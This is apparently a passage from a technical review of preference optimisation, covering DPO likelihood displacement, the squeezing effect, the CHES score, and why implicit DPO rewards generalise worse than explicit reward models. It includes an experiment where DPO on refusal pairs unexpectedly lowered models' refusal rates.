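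The measurements support the mechanism only loosely. In all six cases, the part of $W_+-W_-$ perpendicular to the chosen token's unembedding was longer than the parallel part, so unrelated tokens could gain probability. But the imbalance was greatest for "No" over "Never" in Gemma 2B, where the perpendicular part had length 3.14 and the parallel part 0.16, and the shift to "Yes" was weakest in that case. The length of the perpendicular part doesn't show which tokens it points towards.

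### Refusals that became compliance

The safety experiment used full responses. Razin and colleagues tried to make Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, refuse more. They sampled two replies from each model to each of about 370 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark. They always labeled a refusal as preferred over a compliant reply, and used a general reward model to rank two replies of the same kind. For more than 70% of the prompts, both replies were refusals.

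One pass of DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. After training, the models complied with some prompts they had refused twice when Razin and colleagues were collecting the data.

The results were similar when Razin and colleagues chose the winners of such ties at random, so they do not seem to depend on the reward model favouring the softer of two refusals and so teaching the policy to comply. Random winners also rule out the simplest version of the "Never" to "No" explanation, because the differences between two refusals then have no consistent direction and the first updates from those pairs cancel on average. The drop must depend on what happens after the policy starts to fit individual pairs. Because the pairs came from the model itself, the identity in *From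 r to Q* already implies that the average log-probability of such replies falls as the model changes, but it doesn't explain why the probability went to harmful replies rather than to other refusals.

Refusing may be a fragile behaviour that many kinds of training disturb. Razin and colleagues cite earlier work in which supervised fine-tuning on apparently harmless data weakened refusals. They also trained forcefully, using the highest of five learning rates at which the loss still fell over the run. However, DPO didn't lower refusal rates when the human-labelled pairs each contained one refusal and one compliant reply written by other models. Those runs used a learning rate five times lower, so the choice of pairs may not explain the whole difference.

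### A score for similar pairs

To predict which pairs cause displacement, Razin and colleagues defined the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $S_+$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and $S_-$ the same sum for the rejected response. Then

$$\mathrm{CHES}=S_+^\top S_- - \|S_+\|^2 = -\,S_+^\top\,(S_+-S_-).$$

The second form connects the CHES score to the update rule. If $S_+$ and $S_-$ were the responses' features, a training step would change the chosen response's score in proportion to $S_+^\top(S_+-S_-)$. A positive CHES score therefore means that training would lower the score of the response it is meant to favour.

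Suppose the preferred response is a refusal with $S_+=[3,1]$. If the dispreferred response is another refusal with $S_-=[4,1]$, the CHES score is $13-10=3$, which predicts displacement. If it is a compliant reply with $S_-=[1,3]$, the score is $6-10=-4$, so the preferred refusal should become more likely.

The score depends on length because it uses sums over tokens. If the rejected refusal were twice as long, with $S_-=[8,2]$, the score would rise from 3 to 16. Razin and colleagues therefore also define a length-normalised version, which uses averages instead. If the chosen refusal has two tokens, this version gives 0.75 whether the rejected refusal has two tokens or four.

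CHES approximates an exact formula that multiplies each inner product of two hidden embeddings by a coefficient between −2 and 2. CHES sets every coefficient to 1, but in the models and datasets tested, only about 69% of the coefficients were positive on average.

The score still predicted displacement well. They ranked pairs from UltraFeedback by score, took groups of 512 pairs at five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each group separately. Chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other nor the similarity of their last hidden embeddings predicted the result. The comparison omits the difference in length, an obvious alternative predictor, since high-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected response and low-scoring pairs a longer chosen one.

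For the safety data, Razin and colleagues used the length-normalised score and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest values. DPO on this subset raised the refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but with more of the data the rates fell again. The 5% subset is only about 18 pairs, fewer than one training batch. A shorter run could explain why the refusal rate didn't fall, but not why it rose. Pairs of two refusals or two compliant replies tended to score high, so discarding them might work as well, but the researchers didn't include that simpler filter in their comparison.

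The next table gives the average change in the natural-log probability of the chosen responses in the same experiments.

| Training | Gemma 2B IT | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | fell sharply |
| DPO on the filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | rose most |
| DPO with a supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 | no drop, smaller rise than with filtering |

Filtering fixed the drop in refusals but did not stop displacement. In Llama, the typical chosen refusal became about a trillion times less likely, yet the model refused more often. This is possible because a refusal can be worded in many ways, so probability can move from the recorded wordings to others without making the model refuse less. CHES predicts whether the chosen response loses probability, but not which response gains it. Razin and colleagues derive a formula for that as well, but can't say which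 signs its coefficients usually have.

### Pushing down an unlikely response

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, start from the rejected response instead. They write the effect of one small training step on the log-probabilities of possible outputs as a product of three factors:

$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x_o)\approx-\eta\;A(x_o)\;K(x_o,x_u)\;G(x_u).$$

Here $x_u$ is the text in the training step and $x_o$ the text on which we observe the effect. $G$ comes from the loss and gives the direction and size of the push on the logits at $x_u$. $K$ comes from the network and measures how strongly a change at $x_u$ carries over to $x_o$. $A$ comes from the softmax, which makes the probabilities sum to one.

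Ren and Sutherland call their main finding the squeezing effect. Lowering the log-probability of one token by gradient descent reduces that token's logit but raises each other token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability. The most likely of these other tokens gets the biggest increase and takes probability from the rest. The table shows a step of size 1 on four tokens, first when training only lowers the rejected token's probability, then when it also raises the chosen token's.

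| Token | Before | Rejected pushed down only | Chosen also pushed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 0.80 | 0.890 | 0.753 |
| Second favourite | 0.15 | 0.087 | 0.141 |
| Chosen | 0.04 | 0.021 | 0.102 |
| Rejected | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

In the third column, the favourite gains 0.09, although the rejected token had a probability of only 0.01. Most of the gain comes from the second favourite and the chosen token. The effect strengthens as the rejected token becomes less likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) points out that DPO itself makes that token less likely, so squeezing gets worse as training continues. In models that process images and text, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) traces the same problem to "easy negatives", rejected responses to which the model already assigns a low probability.

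In the last column, pushing the chosen token up lowers every other logit in proportion to its probability, which exactly cancels the squeeze. Only the chosen and rejected logits move, as in a tabular policy. Razin and colleagues prove that if the hidden embedding $h$ is fixed and each response is one token, the chosen token's probability cannot fall. Squeezing therefore can't explain their one-token results, which require $h$ to change.

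In longer responses, the two pushes cancel only while both responses share the same preceding text. After the first token on which they differ, each position belongs to one response, and the rejected response's positions get only the downward push. The softmax then concentrates probability at those positions on the tokens that were already most likely. Shared weights can carry this effect over to other text, and it reaches the chosen response only through this shared representation.

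Ren and Sutherland tested their account on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, tracking the probabilities of various responses to 500 training prompts during DPO. Paraphrases of the chosen responses lost probability more slowly than paraphrases of the rejected ones, although neither appeared in training. This is an effect of the representation, since training updates on a response partly carry over to its paraphrases. Nearly everything they tracked lost probability, except a sequence made of the model's most likely token at each position of the chosen response. Over eight passes through the data, this sequence's log-probability rose from −113 to −63. Each of its tokens is predicted from the preceding text of the chosen response, not from the sequence's own earlier tokens, so the sequence isn't a reply that the model would write. Its rise means that the next-token distributions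 became more concentrated, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could make a model repeat phrases.

### What the loss contributes

*3D-Properties* gives a third explanation, based on the loss, for the movement of probability to unseen responses, which it calls the "dispersion effect". The paper calculates how the DPO loss changes with the two probabilities and finds that the gradient for the rejected response is larger than that for the chosen one by a factor of

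$$\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)}.$$

As the rejected response becomes unlikely, this ratio grows without limit, and the paper concludes that DPO ends up only suppressing rejected responses.

This asymmetry depends on the choice of variable. A network doesn't adjust probabilities directly, and the two gradients are equal and opposite with respect to log-probabilities. *3D-Properties* notes in its appendix that the gradients on individual token logits are of similar size, so the ratio alone can't explain dispersion.

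The paper's toy experiment also suggests that the network is the cause. It has four prompts and ten responses, of which eight start with a probability of 0.12 each. The two unseen responses share the remaining 0.04. Training a small neural network with DPO first raises the probability of the chosen responses and later lowers it, while the unseen responses become more likely. In a tabular policy trained by plain gradient descent from the same start, the unseen responses' total probability could only fall, so the rise must come from the network's shared parameters or from the optimiser.

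*C2-DPO* (2025) describes DPO-style losses as under-specified because they ignore the total probability of the chosen and rejected responses, and it attributes the collapse of the chosen response's probability to this omission. The loss therefore allows that probability to fall, but the representation and the training procedure determine whether it does.

### Pairs from the model itself

If squeezing is worst when the rejected response is unlikely, pairs sampled from the current model should be safer than pairs from elsewhere. Ren and Sutherland give this as one reason such on-policy pairs often work better. *3D-Properties* tested the idea on mathematics with two Baichuan2 models. The on-policy pairs were sampled from the 33-billion-parameter model and also used for the 13-billion-parameter one, because the two models' outputs are similar. In the off-policy pairs, the chosen responses were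 the dataset's own solutions and the rejected ones came from a Qwen model. The scores are the percentage of fully correct answers on two benchmarks combined, as judged by GPT-4.

| Chosen / rejected | 13B: score | 13B: chosen log-probability per token | 33B: score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 32.2 | – | 44.5 |
| On-policy / on-policy | 37.1 | −0.92 to −0.97 | 47.5 |
| Off-policy / on-policy | 32.9 | −1.68 to −1.63 | 44.2 |
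| On-policy / off-policy | 28.3 | −0.95 to −0.88 | 44.5 |
| Off-policy / off-policy | 26.8 | −1.75 to −1.66 | 46.6 |

On-policy pairs gave the best results at both sizes. At 13 billion parameters, they were the only pairs whose chosen responses became less likely. In the worst run, the chosen responses became more likely, but the model solved fewer problems than before training. The larger model fits the pattern less well, since its second-best result came from entirely off-policy pairs.

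The safety experiment shows a drawback of on-policy sampling, because the model itself generated all of the harmful pairs. Sampling both responses from one model makes the rejected response more likely, which reduces squeezing, but it also tends to produce similar responses, for which CHES predicts more displacement. A mathematics model often writes one right and one wrong solution to the same problem, and *3D-Properties* discarded prompts whose samples were uniformly good or bad. A safety-trained model, however, mostly writes two refusals, and Razin and colleagues kept those pairs in the data.

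Razin and colleagues suggest that almost any displacement is harmful in mathematics because few responses are correct. This holds if a "response" means a final answer, but a full solution has many correct wordings. In the on-policy runs on Baichuan2, accuracy rose even though probability moved away from the chosen solutions. Displacement is harmful when the responses that gain probability are worse than those that lose it. We can check this by sampling from the trained model and judging the replies, but not from the probabilities of the training pairs.

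### Protecting the chosen response

Many proposed remedies keep the chosen response's probability up. DPO-Positive, from the *Smaug* paper, subtracts the penalty

$$\lambda\max\!\left(0,\;\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\right)$$

from the log-ratio margin inside the DPO loss. The penalty applies only when the chosen response has become less likely than it was under the reference. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes its original purpose as preserving high likelihoods when the two responses differ by only a few edits. *C2-DPO* instead constrains how much probability the pair can lose, and proves that under a suitable constraint the chosen response always gains and the rejected one always loses. Adding a supervised term to the loss has a similar aim. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, it turned the fall of 48.1 in the chosen log-probability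 into a rise of 28.6.

Other remedies weaken the downward push on the rejected response. Flex-DPO, from *3D-Properties*, uses a smaller $\beta$ for the rejected response than for the chosen one. It raised Baichuan2 33B's score on a set of MATH problems from 29.9% to 30.1%, which is too small a change to mean much. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) uses prior knowledge to soften the push and reports much less squeezing. Ren and Sutherland make the rejected response more likely before DPO starts, by including it in supervised fine-tuning. With ChatGPT as judge, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons against a model fine-tuned only on chosen responses. After four passes of DPO on both models, it won 69%. With Claude as judge, its share rose from 47% to 60%.

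If the best response is missing from the data, however, protecting the chosen response's probability can prevent training from reaching the best one. In the corrected version of Song and colleagues' three-response example, DPO moves nearly all the probability to the unseen best response and earns an average reward of 9.95 out of 10. Suppose instead that the two seen responses must keep the total probability of 2/3 that they had under the reference, a simple constraint of the kind that *C2-DPO* proposes. The only policy in the example's log-linear class that satisfies this constraint is the reference itself, so the average reward stays at 5.5.

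DPO-Positive still allows some probability to move to the unseen best response. If the chosen response wins every comparison and $\lambda=5$, the DPO-Positive loss is lowest when the unseen best response has a probability of 0.44, which gives an average reward of 6.4. Under plain DPO, the average reward would keep rising towards 10. The penalty would be just as strict if the unseen response were terrible, and the restriction would then be valuable.

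The choice is less stark in language models, since a supervised term can raise the probability of the chosen wording and similar good wordings together. In the safety experiment, this term prevented the collapse in refusals. But filtering improved refusals more without stopping the probability of the chosen responses from falling, so keeping that probability up was not necessary there.

Two other results suggest that the downward push helps a model generalise. When *3D-Properties* lowered the rejected response's $\beta$ in Flex-DPO and kept the chosen response's at 0.1, the generated poems improved until the rejected response's $\beta$ reached about 0.08, then got worse as it fell further. The paper conjectures that when the push is too weak, DPO behaves like supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses and generalises less well. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model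 Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the upward push from the downward one and measures which of them moves a model towards its final behaviour. On prompts unlike the training data, the downward push contributes later in training, and the paper suggests that this may be part of DPO's advantage over supervised fine-tuning. If so, a remedy that removes most of the downward push would also remove some of the benefit of training on pairs.

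## One network, two ways to compute the reward

DPO's implicit reward can rank any two responses, just as an explicit reward model can. Both can start from the same network and learn from the same pairs with the same loss. The explicit reward model takes the hidden representation $h(x,y)$, the vector that the network computes after reading the prompt and the whole response, and multiplies it by a trainable vector $u$, called a linear head:

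$$r_{\text{explicit}}(x,y)=u^\top h(x,y).$$

The implicit reward instead compares the response's probability under the trained and reference policies. If the two rewards rank new responses differently, the cause must be the formula or how training acts on it.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds of reward on each of three datasets: UltraFeedback, Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations with human preference labels. They tested each reward on new pairs from its own dataset and on five other datasets. The table gives the percentage of pairs each reward ranked correctly, averaged over the three training datasets.

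| Starting network | Own dataset: implicit | Own dataset: explicit | Other datasets: implicit | Other datasets: explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 73.4 | 74.5 | 60.3 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 78.8 | 77.8 | 66.1 | 67.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.8 | 77.6 | 64.1 | 67.3 |

The two rewards fitted the training data about equally well. The explicit reward was more accurate in only 52% of the experiments on new pairs from the same dataset, but in over 90% on the other datasets.

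Two further settings, both using Gemma 2B, each changed one thing. One tested the rewards on ranking Llama 3 responses to UltraFeedback prompts. The other trained them on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on ranking summaries of news articles. The explicit reward did better in both. Across all five settings, the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower than the explicit reward's on average, and 7% lower at worst.

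For some combinations of datasets, the implicit reward was more accurate. After training on Chatbot Arena, Gemma 2B's implicit reward ranked 67.0% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly, and its explicit reward ranked 66.2%. The two kinds of reward also differed in training as well as formula, because Lin and colleagues tuned each method separately. They trained the explicit rewards for one pass over the data and the implicit ones for two passes at a fifth of the learning rate.

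A similar gap appears in *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences. The implicit reward of Tülu 3 8B after DPO scores 55.4 on average, and an explicit reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B scores 64.7, but the two were not trained on the same data.

### Reworded answers and unfamiliar subjects

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison, training both rewards with the same learning rate for five passes over the data. They started from six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and used three random seeds for each. They trained on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback or 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a dataset of solutions to math problems. Both rewards reached over 99% accuracy on the training pairs.

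The tests used UltraFeedback responses that GPT-4.1 had reworded or translated while keeping their meaning, as well as mathematics and code pairs from RewardBench. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the six models.

| Training pairs | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, new pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | The same, reworded | 68.7 | 57.9 |
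| UltraFeedback | The same, in French | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| UltraFeedback | The same, in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench code | 75.4 | 83.0 |
| RewardMATH | RewardMATH, new pairs | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench mathematics | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench code | 60.4 | 74.0 |
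| RewardMATH | UltraFeedback, all four versions | 48.1 | 46.1 |

The explicit reward did better on new wordings of familiar material, but when the subject changed, the implicit reward often did as well or better. On the RewardBench mathematics pairs, the implicit reward did far better after training on general chat than after training on mathematics. What it learned from RewardMATH worked almost perfectly on other RewardMATH pairs but did not help on mathematics from another source. The explicit reward showed the opposite pattern.

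Lin and colleagues found almost no gap between the two rewards on new pairs from the training dataset, whereas here the gap is more than ten points on UltraFeedback. The implicit reward's advantage on new subjects also conflicts with their results for Gemma 2B. After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit reward led by 83.0% to 71.7% on RewardBench's reasoning pairs, which include mathematics and code. The amount of data may explain both differences. They used roughly 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs and at most two passes, while the five passes over 2,000 pairs used here make it much easier to memorise particular wordings. The implicit reward's advantage on new subjects is therefore less certain than its weakness on new wordings.

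### When the two procedures must agree

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why two-stage RLHF should ever beat offline training, since the reward model is trained only on preference pairs that could be used to train the policy directly. They prove that, under certain conditions, training a reward model first does not change the result.

Their first theorem leaves out the reference policy and replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability across responses. It requires exact optimisation and a reward class that consists of the functions $\log\pi(y\mid x)$ for all policies $\pi$ in the policy class. It places no condition on the number of pairs or which responses they cover.

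The proof has two steps. Offline training and reward modelling maximise the same likelihood over the same set of functions, so they find the same function, and the fitted reward is $\hat r=\log\hat\pi$, where $\hat\pi$ is the policy from offline training. The second stage of RLHF then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)-\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi),$$

which is largest when $\pi=\hat\pi$.

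The second theorem restores the reference policy and equates RLHF with DPO. It needs a further condition, because multiplying a policy by the reference can produce a policy outside the class. The class must contain both the policy that minimises the DPO loss and the policy that best fits the preferences without a reference, where each is chosen from all possible policies.

Practitioners often build the reward model from the same architecture as the policy, which comes close to the matching condition but doesn't guarantee it. The reward model applies a linear head to the finished response, while the policy multiplies next-token probabilities, and these two computations may not be able to express the same functions.

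The proofs also assume for simplicity that each loss has a single best solution. If there are several, the proofs show only that the two procedures have the same set of solutions. Preference data usually allow many solutions, as the example with responses A, B and C showed, and the theorems don't determine which one gradient descent will reach. Training with two different formulas for the reward can reach different solutions even when both fit the same pairs perfectly.

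### Summaries by Pythia models

To find out where practice departs from the theorems, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO for both offline and online training, so that the optimiser could not explain any difference in results. They started the explicit reward model from the same fine-tuned network as offline DPO and trained it on the same pairs. For online training, the current policy generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new DPO pair.

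With GPT-4o as judge, online training's win rate stayed 10 to 12 points above that of offline DPO as the amount of preference data varied. A round of online training also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO, with no new human labels. A second pass of offline DPO with the same number of steps didn't close the gap.

They then tested five explanations.

| Possible advantage of online training | Evidence | What happened |
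|---|---|---|
| Fresh samples carry new information | All their labels come from a reward model trained on the old pairs | No new information about the judges |
| It keeps the policy closer to the reference | Both methods used the same form of regularisation | The gap remained |
| Extra samples make optimisation easier | They almost tripled the number of prompts for online training | Almost no further gain |
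| The reward model makes better use of varied data | They took all pairs from one model, with GPT-4o's labels | Online training still improved the DPO policy |
| The reward model copes better with unfamiliar responses | They compared the rewards on familiar and unfamiliar responses | The explicit reward was better on both |

The first row is correct about information, but the offline loss does not determine the probabilities of unseen responses, and fresh samples let the reward model's scores influence them. The second row weakens Song and colleagues' coverage explanation but does not rule it out. Their remedy, HyPO, also performed worse than PPO.

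For the last row, Swamy and colleagues compared the explicit reward, DPO's implicit reward, and a version of the implicit reward without the reference policy. On new pairs similar to the training pairs, the explicit reward predicted preferences best and DPO's implicit reward worst. The order was the same when each reward was used to pick the best of many summaries written by the trained models. Removing the reference policy therefore reduced the difference but did not eliminate it. However, the explicit reward models had a learning rate ten times that of the other two, so the formula may not explain the whole difference.

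Better performance on unfamiliar responses thus goes with better performance on familiar ones, which the theorems don't predict. Swamy and colleagues explain this by a generation–verification gap, meaning that judging a summary is simpler than writing a good one. They assume that neural networks learn simpler functions from fewer examples. The reward model then finds a simple reward, and reinforcement learning only has to search the policies that are best for some simple reward, whereas offline training searches all policies. Their explanation draws on the same idea as the sample-efficiency theory of Shi and colleagues, in which a policy must represent the value of every unfinished response.

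A third theorem makes the search argument precise by showing that RLHF with a simple reward class gives the same policy as offline training restricted to policies that are best for some simple reward. The theorem assumes that the policy class contains the ideal policy for the learned reward, and that the log-probabilities of the restricted offline solution form a simple reward. Nobody has a practical way to impose this restriction directly on DPO.

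The evidence that rewards are simpler is indirect. A reward model much smaller than the policy chose among the policy's summaries about as well as a reward model of the policy's size, and a much larger one did no better. This suggests that a small network is enough to judge these summaries, but it doesn't measure how large a network is needed to write them.

### When writing is no harder than judging

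The explanation predicts that the online advantage should disappear if writing a good response is no harder than judging one. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways.

First, they asked for two-word summaries, with at most 5 tokens instead of 53. When summaries are this short, a policy has hardly any unfinished responses to evaluate. Online training on these summaries improved the win rate by about one point at most.

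Second, they replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, a measure that roughly counts how many words of a human-written summary appear in the same order in the model's summary. Computing this score requires the human summary, and a model that had that summary could copy it. Online training did not improve the score, but a second pass of offline DPO raised it slightly, so the policy could still improve.

Both results match the prediction, but other explanations are possible. The policy generated its 25 candidates at a temperature of 0.1, which makes sampling nearly deterministic. With only two words to vary, many candidates were probably identical, which would make the best and worst an uninformative pair. In the ROUGE-L test, a reward model has no access to the human summary of a new post, so its feedback may have been poor. Measuring how varied the candidates were and how accurate the reward model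 was in each test would separate these explanations.

### A word that training never showed

Razin and colleagues offer a different reason for the gap, which is that the implicit reward depends more on the exact tokens of a response. They analyse a single training step in which the network's hidden representations stay fixed. For the explicit reward, only the linear head changes, and the reward of any response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ changes in proportion to

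$$h(\bar x,\bar y)^\top\big(h(x,y_w)-h(x,y_l)\big).$$

This is the same rule as for log-linear policies, with the hidden representations as features. Since those representations often encode meaning, a response that means the same as the chosen one should gain reward even if the two share no words.

The implicit reward scores each token from the representation of the text before it and the token's own unembedding. If only the unembeddings change, then for one-word responses to the same prompt, the change in a word's implicit reward is proportional to

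$$\mathbf 1[\bar y=y_w]-\mathbf 1[\bar y=y_l]-\big(\pi(y_w\mid x)-\pi(y_l\mid x)\big),$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The last part comes from normalisation and is the same for every word.

Suppose a model learns to prefer "yes" to "no", and the explicit reward's hidden representation has one coordinate for agreement: 1 for "yes", 0.9 for "sure", −0.9 for "never" and −1 for "no". The table gives the changes up to a constant factor in each column.

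| Word | In the training pair? | Starting probability | Change in implicit reward | Change in explicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | chosen | 0.5 | +0.6 | +2.0 |
| sure | no | 0.3 | −0.4 | +1.8 |
| never | no | 0.1 | −0.4 | −1.8 |
| no | rejected | 0.1 | −1.4 | −2.0 |

The explicit reward learns to score "sure" higher than "never". The implicit reward lowers both scores by the same amount, so it ranks neither above the other.

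The theorem extends this to whole training runs. It assumes fixed hidden representations, training responses of one token each, a small enough learning rate, and data that both rewards can rank perfectly. Gradient descent then brings both rewards to perfect accuracy on the training pairs. On pairs of tokens that never appeared as responses in training, the implicit reward's accuracy stays at chance, 50%, throughout training. The explicit reward eventually ranks such a pair correctly if the pair is ranked correctly by the direction in the hidden representations that separates chosen from rejected training responses by the widest margin. If the representations are badly organised, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the explicit reward will rank any of these unseen pairs correctly.

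Tabular policies fail for the same reason: each token has its own parameters, and an unseen token's parameters never change. The failure here also depends on the hidden representations staying fixed. If they changed while the unembeddings stayed fixed, as in the analysis of likelihood displacement, unembeddings that encode meaning could lead the implicit reward to prefer "sure" to "never". In a real model both change, so the theorem identifies one tendency but does not predict the outcome.

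For longer responses, the fixed-representation formula compares every token of the new response with every token of the training responses. Matching tokens move the reward in the same direction as similar representations do, but different tokens that would be likely in each other's place can move it in the opposite direction. Training on a chosen response can therefore lower the reward of a paraphrase.

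Razin and colleagues tested this without freezing any parameters. They trained four models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to prefer agreeing with a statement over disagreeing, using four fixed wordings for agreement and four for disagreement. Both rewards ranked these wordings perfectly, on the training statements and on new ones. When the researchers reworded the responses without changing their meaning, the explicit reward still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit reward ranked only about 2% correctly.

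An accuracy of 2% is much worse than guessing, probably because of the choice of words. Two of the four rejected responses began "My judgement", and both reworded agreeing responses began "My response would be". The reworded disagreeing responses began "I lean toward", which no training response did. A model that had learned to make "My" unlikely as a first word would rank nearly every reworded pair backwards. This supports the claim that the implicit reward relies on surface tokens, but with other wordings the accuracy could have been much closer to 50%. The explicit reward evidently did not rely on these openings, although it could have.

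Razin and colleagues tested two other possible causes by computing the explicit reward from the average representation over all response tokens and, separately, removing the reference policy from the implicit reward. Neither change altered the general pattern with Llama 3.1 8B, so the tests did not support either cause.

A further test used a generative reward model, whose reward is the probability it assigns to "Yes" when asked whether a response to a prompt is good. This reward also comes from next-token probabilities, but not those of the response's own tokens. After training on RewardMATH, the model ranked 91.8% of the RewardBench mathematics pairs correctly, compared with 51.5% for the implicit reward. The generative model uses a different loss, so this comparison is less clean than the main one. Still, the result suggests that the implicit reward does poorly because it scores a response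 by the probability of its own tokens.

The surface-token account doesn't explain why the implicit reward sometimes did better on code and mathematics, and Razin and colleagues leave that open. The two accounts also differ on very short responses. Swamy and colleagues expect the gap to vanish there because there is nothing left to plan, while the theorem on unseen tokens shows a gap with one-token responses. The two-word experiment doesn't decide between them because it measured the quality of the policies' summaries, not how well each reward ranked summaries with unfamiliar words.

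### Judging a route without finding one

Razin and colleagues prove that a network's implicit reward can rank responses well without the network learning to write good ones. This contradicts one version of the generation–verification explanation, which holds that the implicit reward ranks badly because the same network has to learn both. For tasks where every response is either correct or incorrect, they construct a policy whose implicit reward puts every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$, although its probability of writing a correct response is at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times the reference policy's. If the reference policy is right once in 100,000 attempts and $e^{\delta/\beta}$ is 10, the new policy ranks perfectly but is right at most once in 10,000 attempts.

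They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding a valid one is believed to be hard in general. They trained Pythia 1B on 1,000 networks of ten points, each with one valid and one invalid route. On new networks, the implicit reward picked out the valid route 99.3% of the time and the explicit reward 98.0%. But when the policy behind the implicit reward had one attempt to write a route for each training and test network, it produced no valid routes.

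This refutes the claim that a policy must generate good responses before its implicit reward can rank responses accurately. It also counts against one part of Swamy and colleagues' account, that the implicit reward is less accurate on new pairs because it has to learn a more complex object. Their main claim, about the quality of trained policies, still stands. Razin and colleagues accept that a generation–verification gap may still explain why RLHF produces better policies than DPO.

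The constructed policy shows how both can be true. Write $k=e^{\delta/\beta}$, and let $p$ be the chance that the reference, continuing from a given beginning, ends with a correct response. If adding the token $s$ changes that chance to $p_s$, the constructed policy multiplies the reference probability of $s$ by

$$\frac{1+(k-1)\,p_s}{1+(k-1)\,p}.$$

Suppose again that the reference is right once in 100,000 attempts, and that a good first token makes success ten times as likely.

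| | $k=10$ | $k=10$ million |
|---|---|---|
| Factor for the good first token | 1.0008 | 9.9 |
| Chance of writing a correct response | 0.0001 | 0.99 |

Ranking responses correctly requires only a positive margin, but generating good ones reliably can require a very large margin. With the small margin, the policy's first-token probabilities barely have to change. Later tokens can distinguish good responses from bad ones, because correctness is easier to determine when a response is nearly complete. With the large margin, the policy has to identify a promising start, which is the planning that Swamy and colleagues consider hard to learn.

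The design of the Hamiltonian experiment still favours the implicit reward, because all the responses are lists of the same ten numbers, so a new test response contains no unfamiliar words. Both explanations could contribute to the gap in ordinary text, and neither group measured how much each contributes.

### From ranking to writing

Conversely, suppose an implicit reward puts every correct response above every incorrect one by at least $\delta$. Then the smallest ratio $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ among correct responses is at least $k$ times the largest among incorrect ones, so the policy's odds of writing a correct response are at least $k$ times the reference's. Perfect ranking of all possible responses would therefore guarantee a policy no worse than the reference, and perfect ranking by a large enough margin would guarantee a good one.

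A test set can't establish this, because it samples only a few of the possible responses. Ten points can be listed in about 3.6 million orders. If a network contains a single Hamiltonian cycle, 20 of those orders describe it, counting every starting point and both directions. An accuracy of 99.3% on random wrong orders would still leave about 25,000 that outrank a typical correct one, and the policy could give them nearly all its probability. Reinforcement learning against an explicit reward with the same accuracy could also produce such a policy.

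Accuracy also depends on which responses the test contains, whereas the policy mostly generates responses to which it assigns high probability. In the safety experiment on likelihood displacement, DPO widened the margin in favour of the chosen refusals, but the models complied with more unsafe requests. Low accuracy can also mislead, because a model that always answers "yes" when it should can rank "never" above "sure" without giving a wrong answer.

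Ranking accuracy matters more directly when the reward is used to label new training data. Lin and colleagues trained Gemma 2B with DPO on UltraFeedback, then ran two more rounds. In each round, the policy generated eight responses per prompt, and the responses with the highest and lowest reward became the next training pair. The length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% after the first DPO stage to 13.9% with the explicit reward and 11.1% with the implicit one. The experiment used one small model and the reported scores have no error bars, but the explicit reward did better, as expected from the accuracy tests.

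Even an explicit reward should separate responses clearly as well as rank them accurately. Razin and colleagues cite earlier proofs that reinforcement learning progresses slowly when a reward barely separates the responses a policy produces. After adjusting for scale, they found that their explicit rewards separated the two responses in a pair more widely than the implicit ones did in both training settings, including on the unfamiliar subjects where the implicit reward was more accurate. One could test both properties on the responses that training will reinforce by sampling pairs from the current policy.
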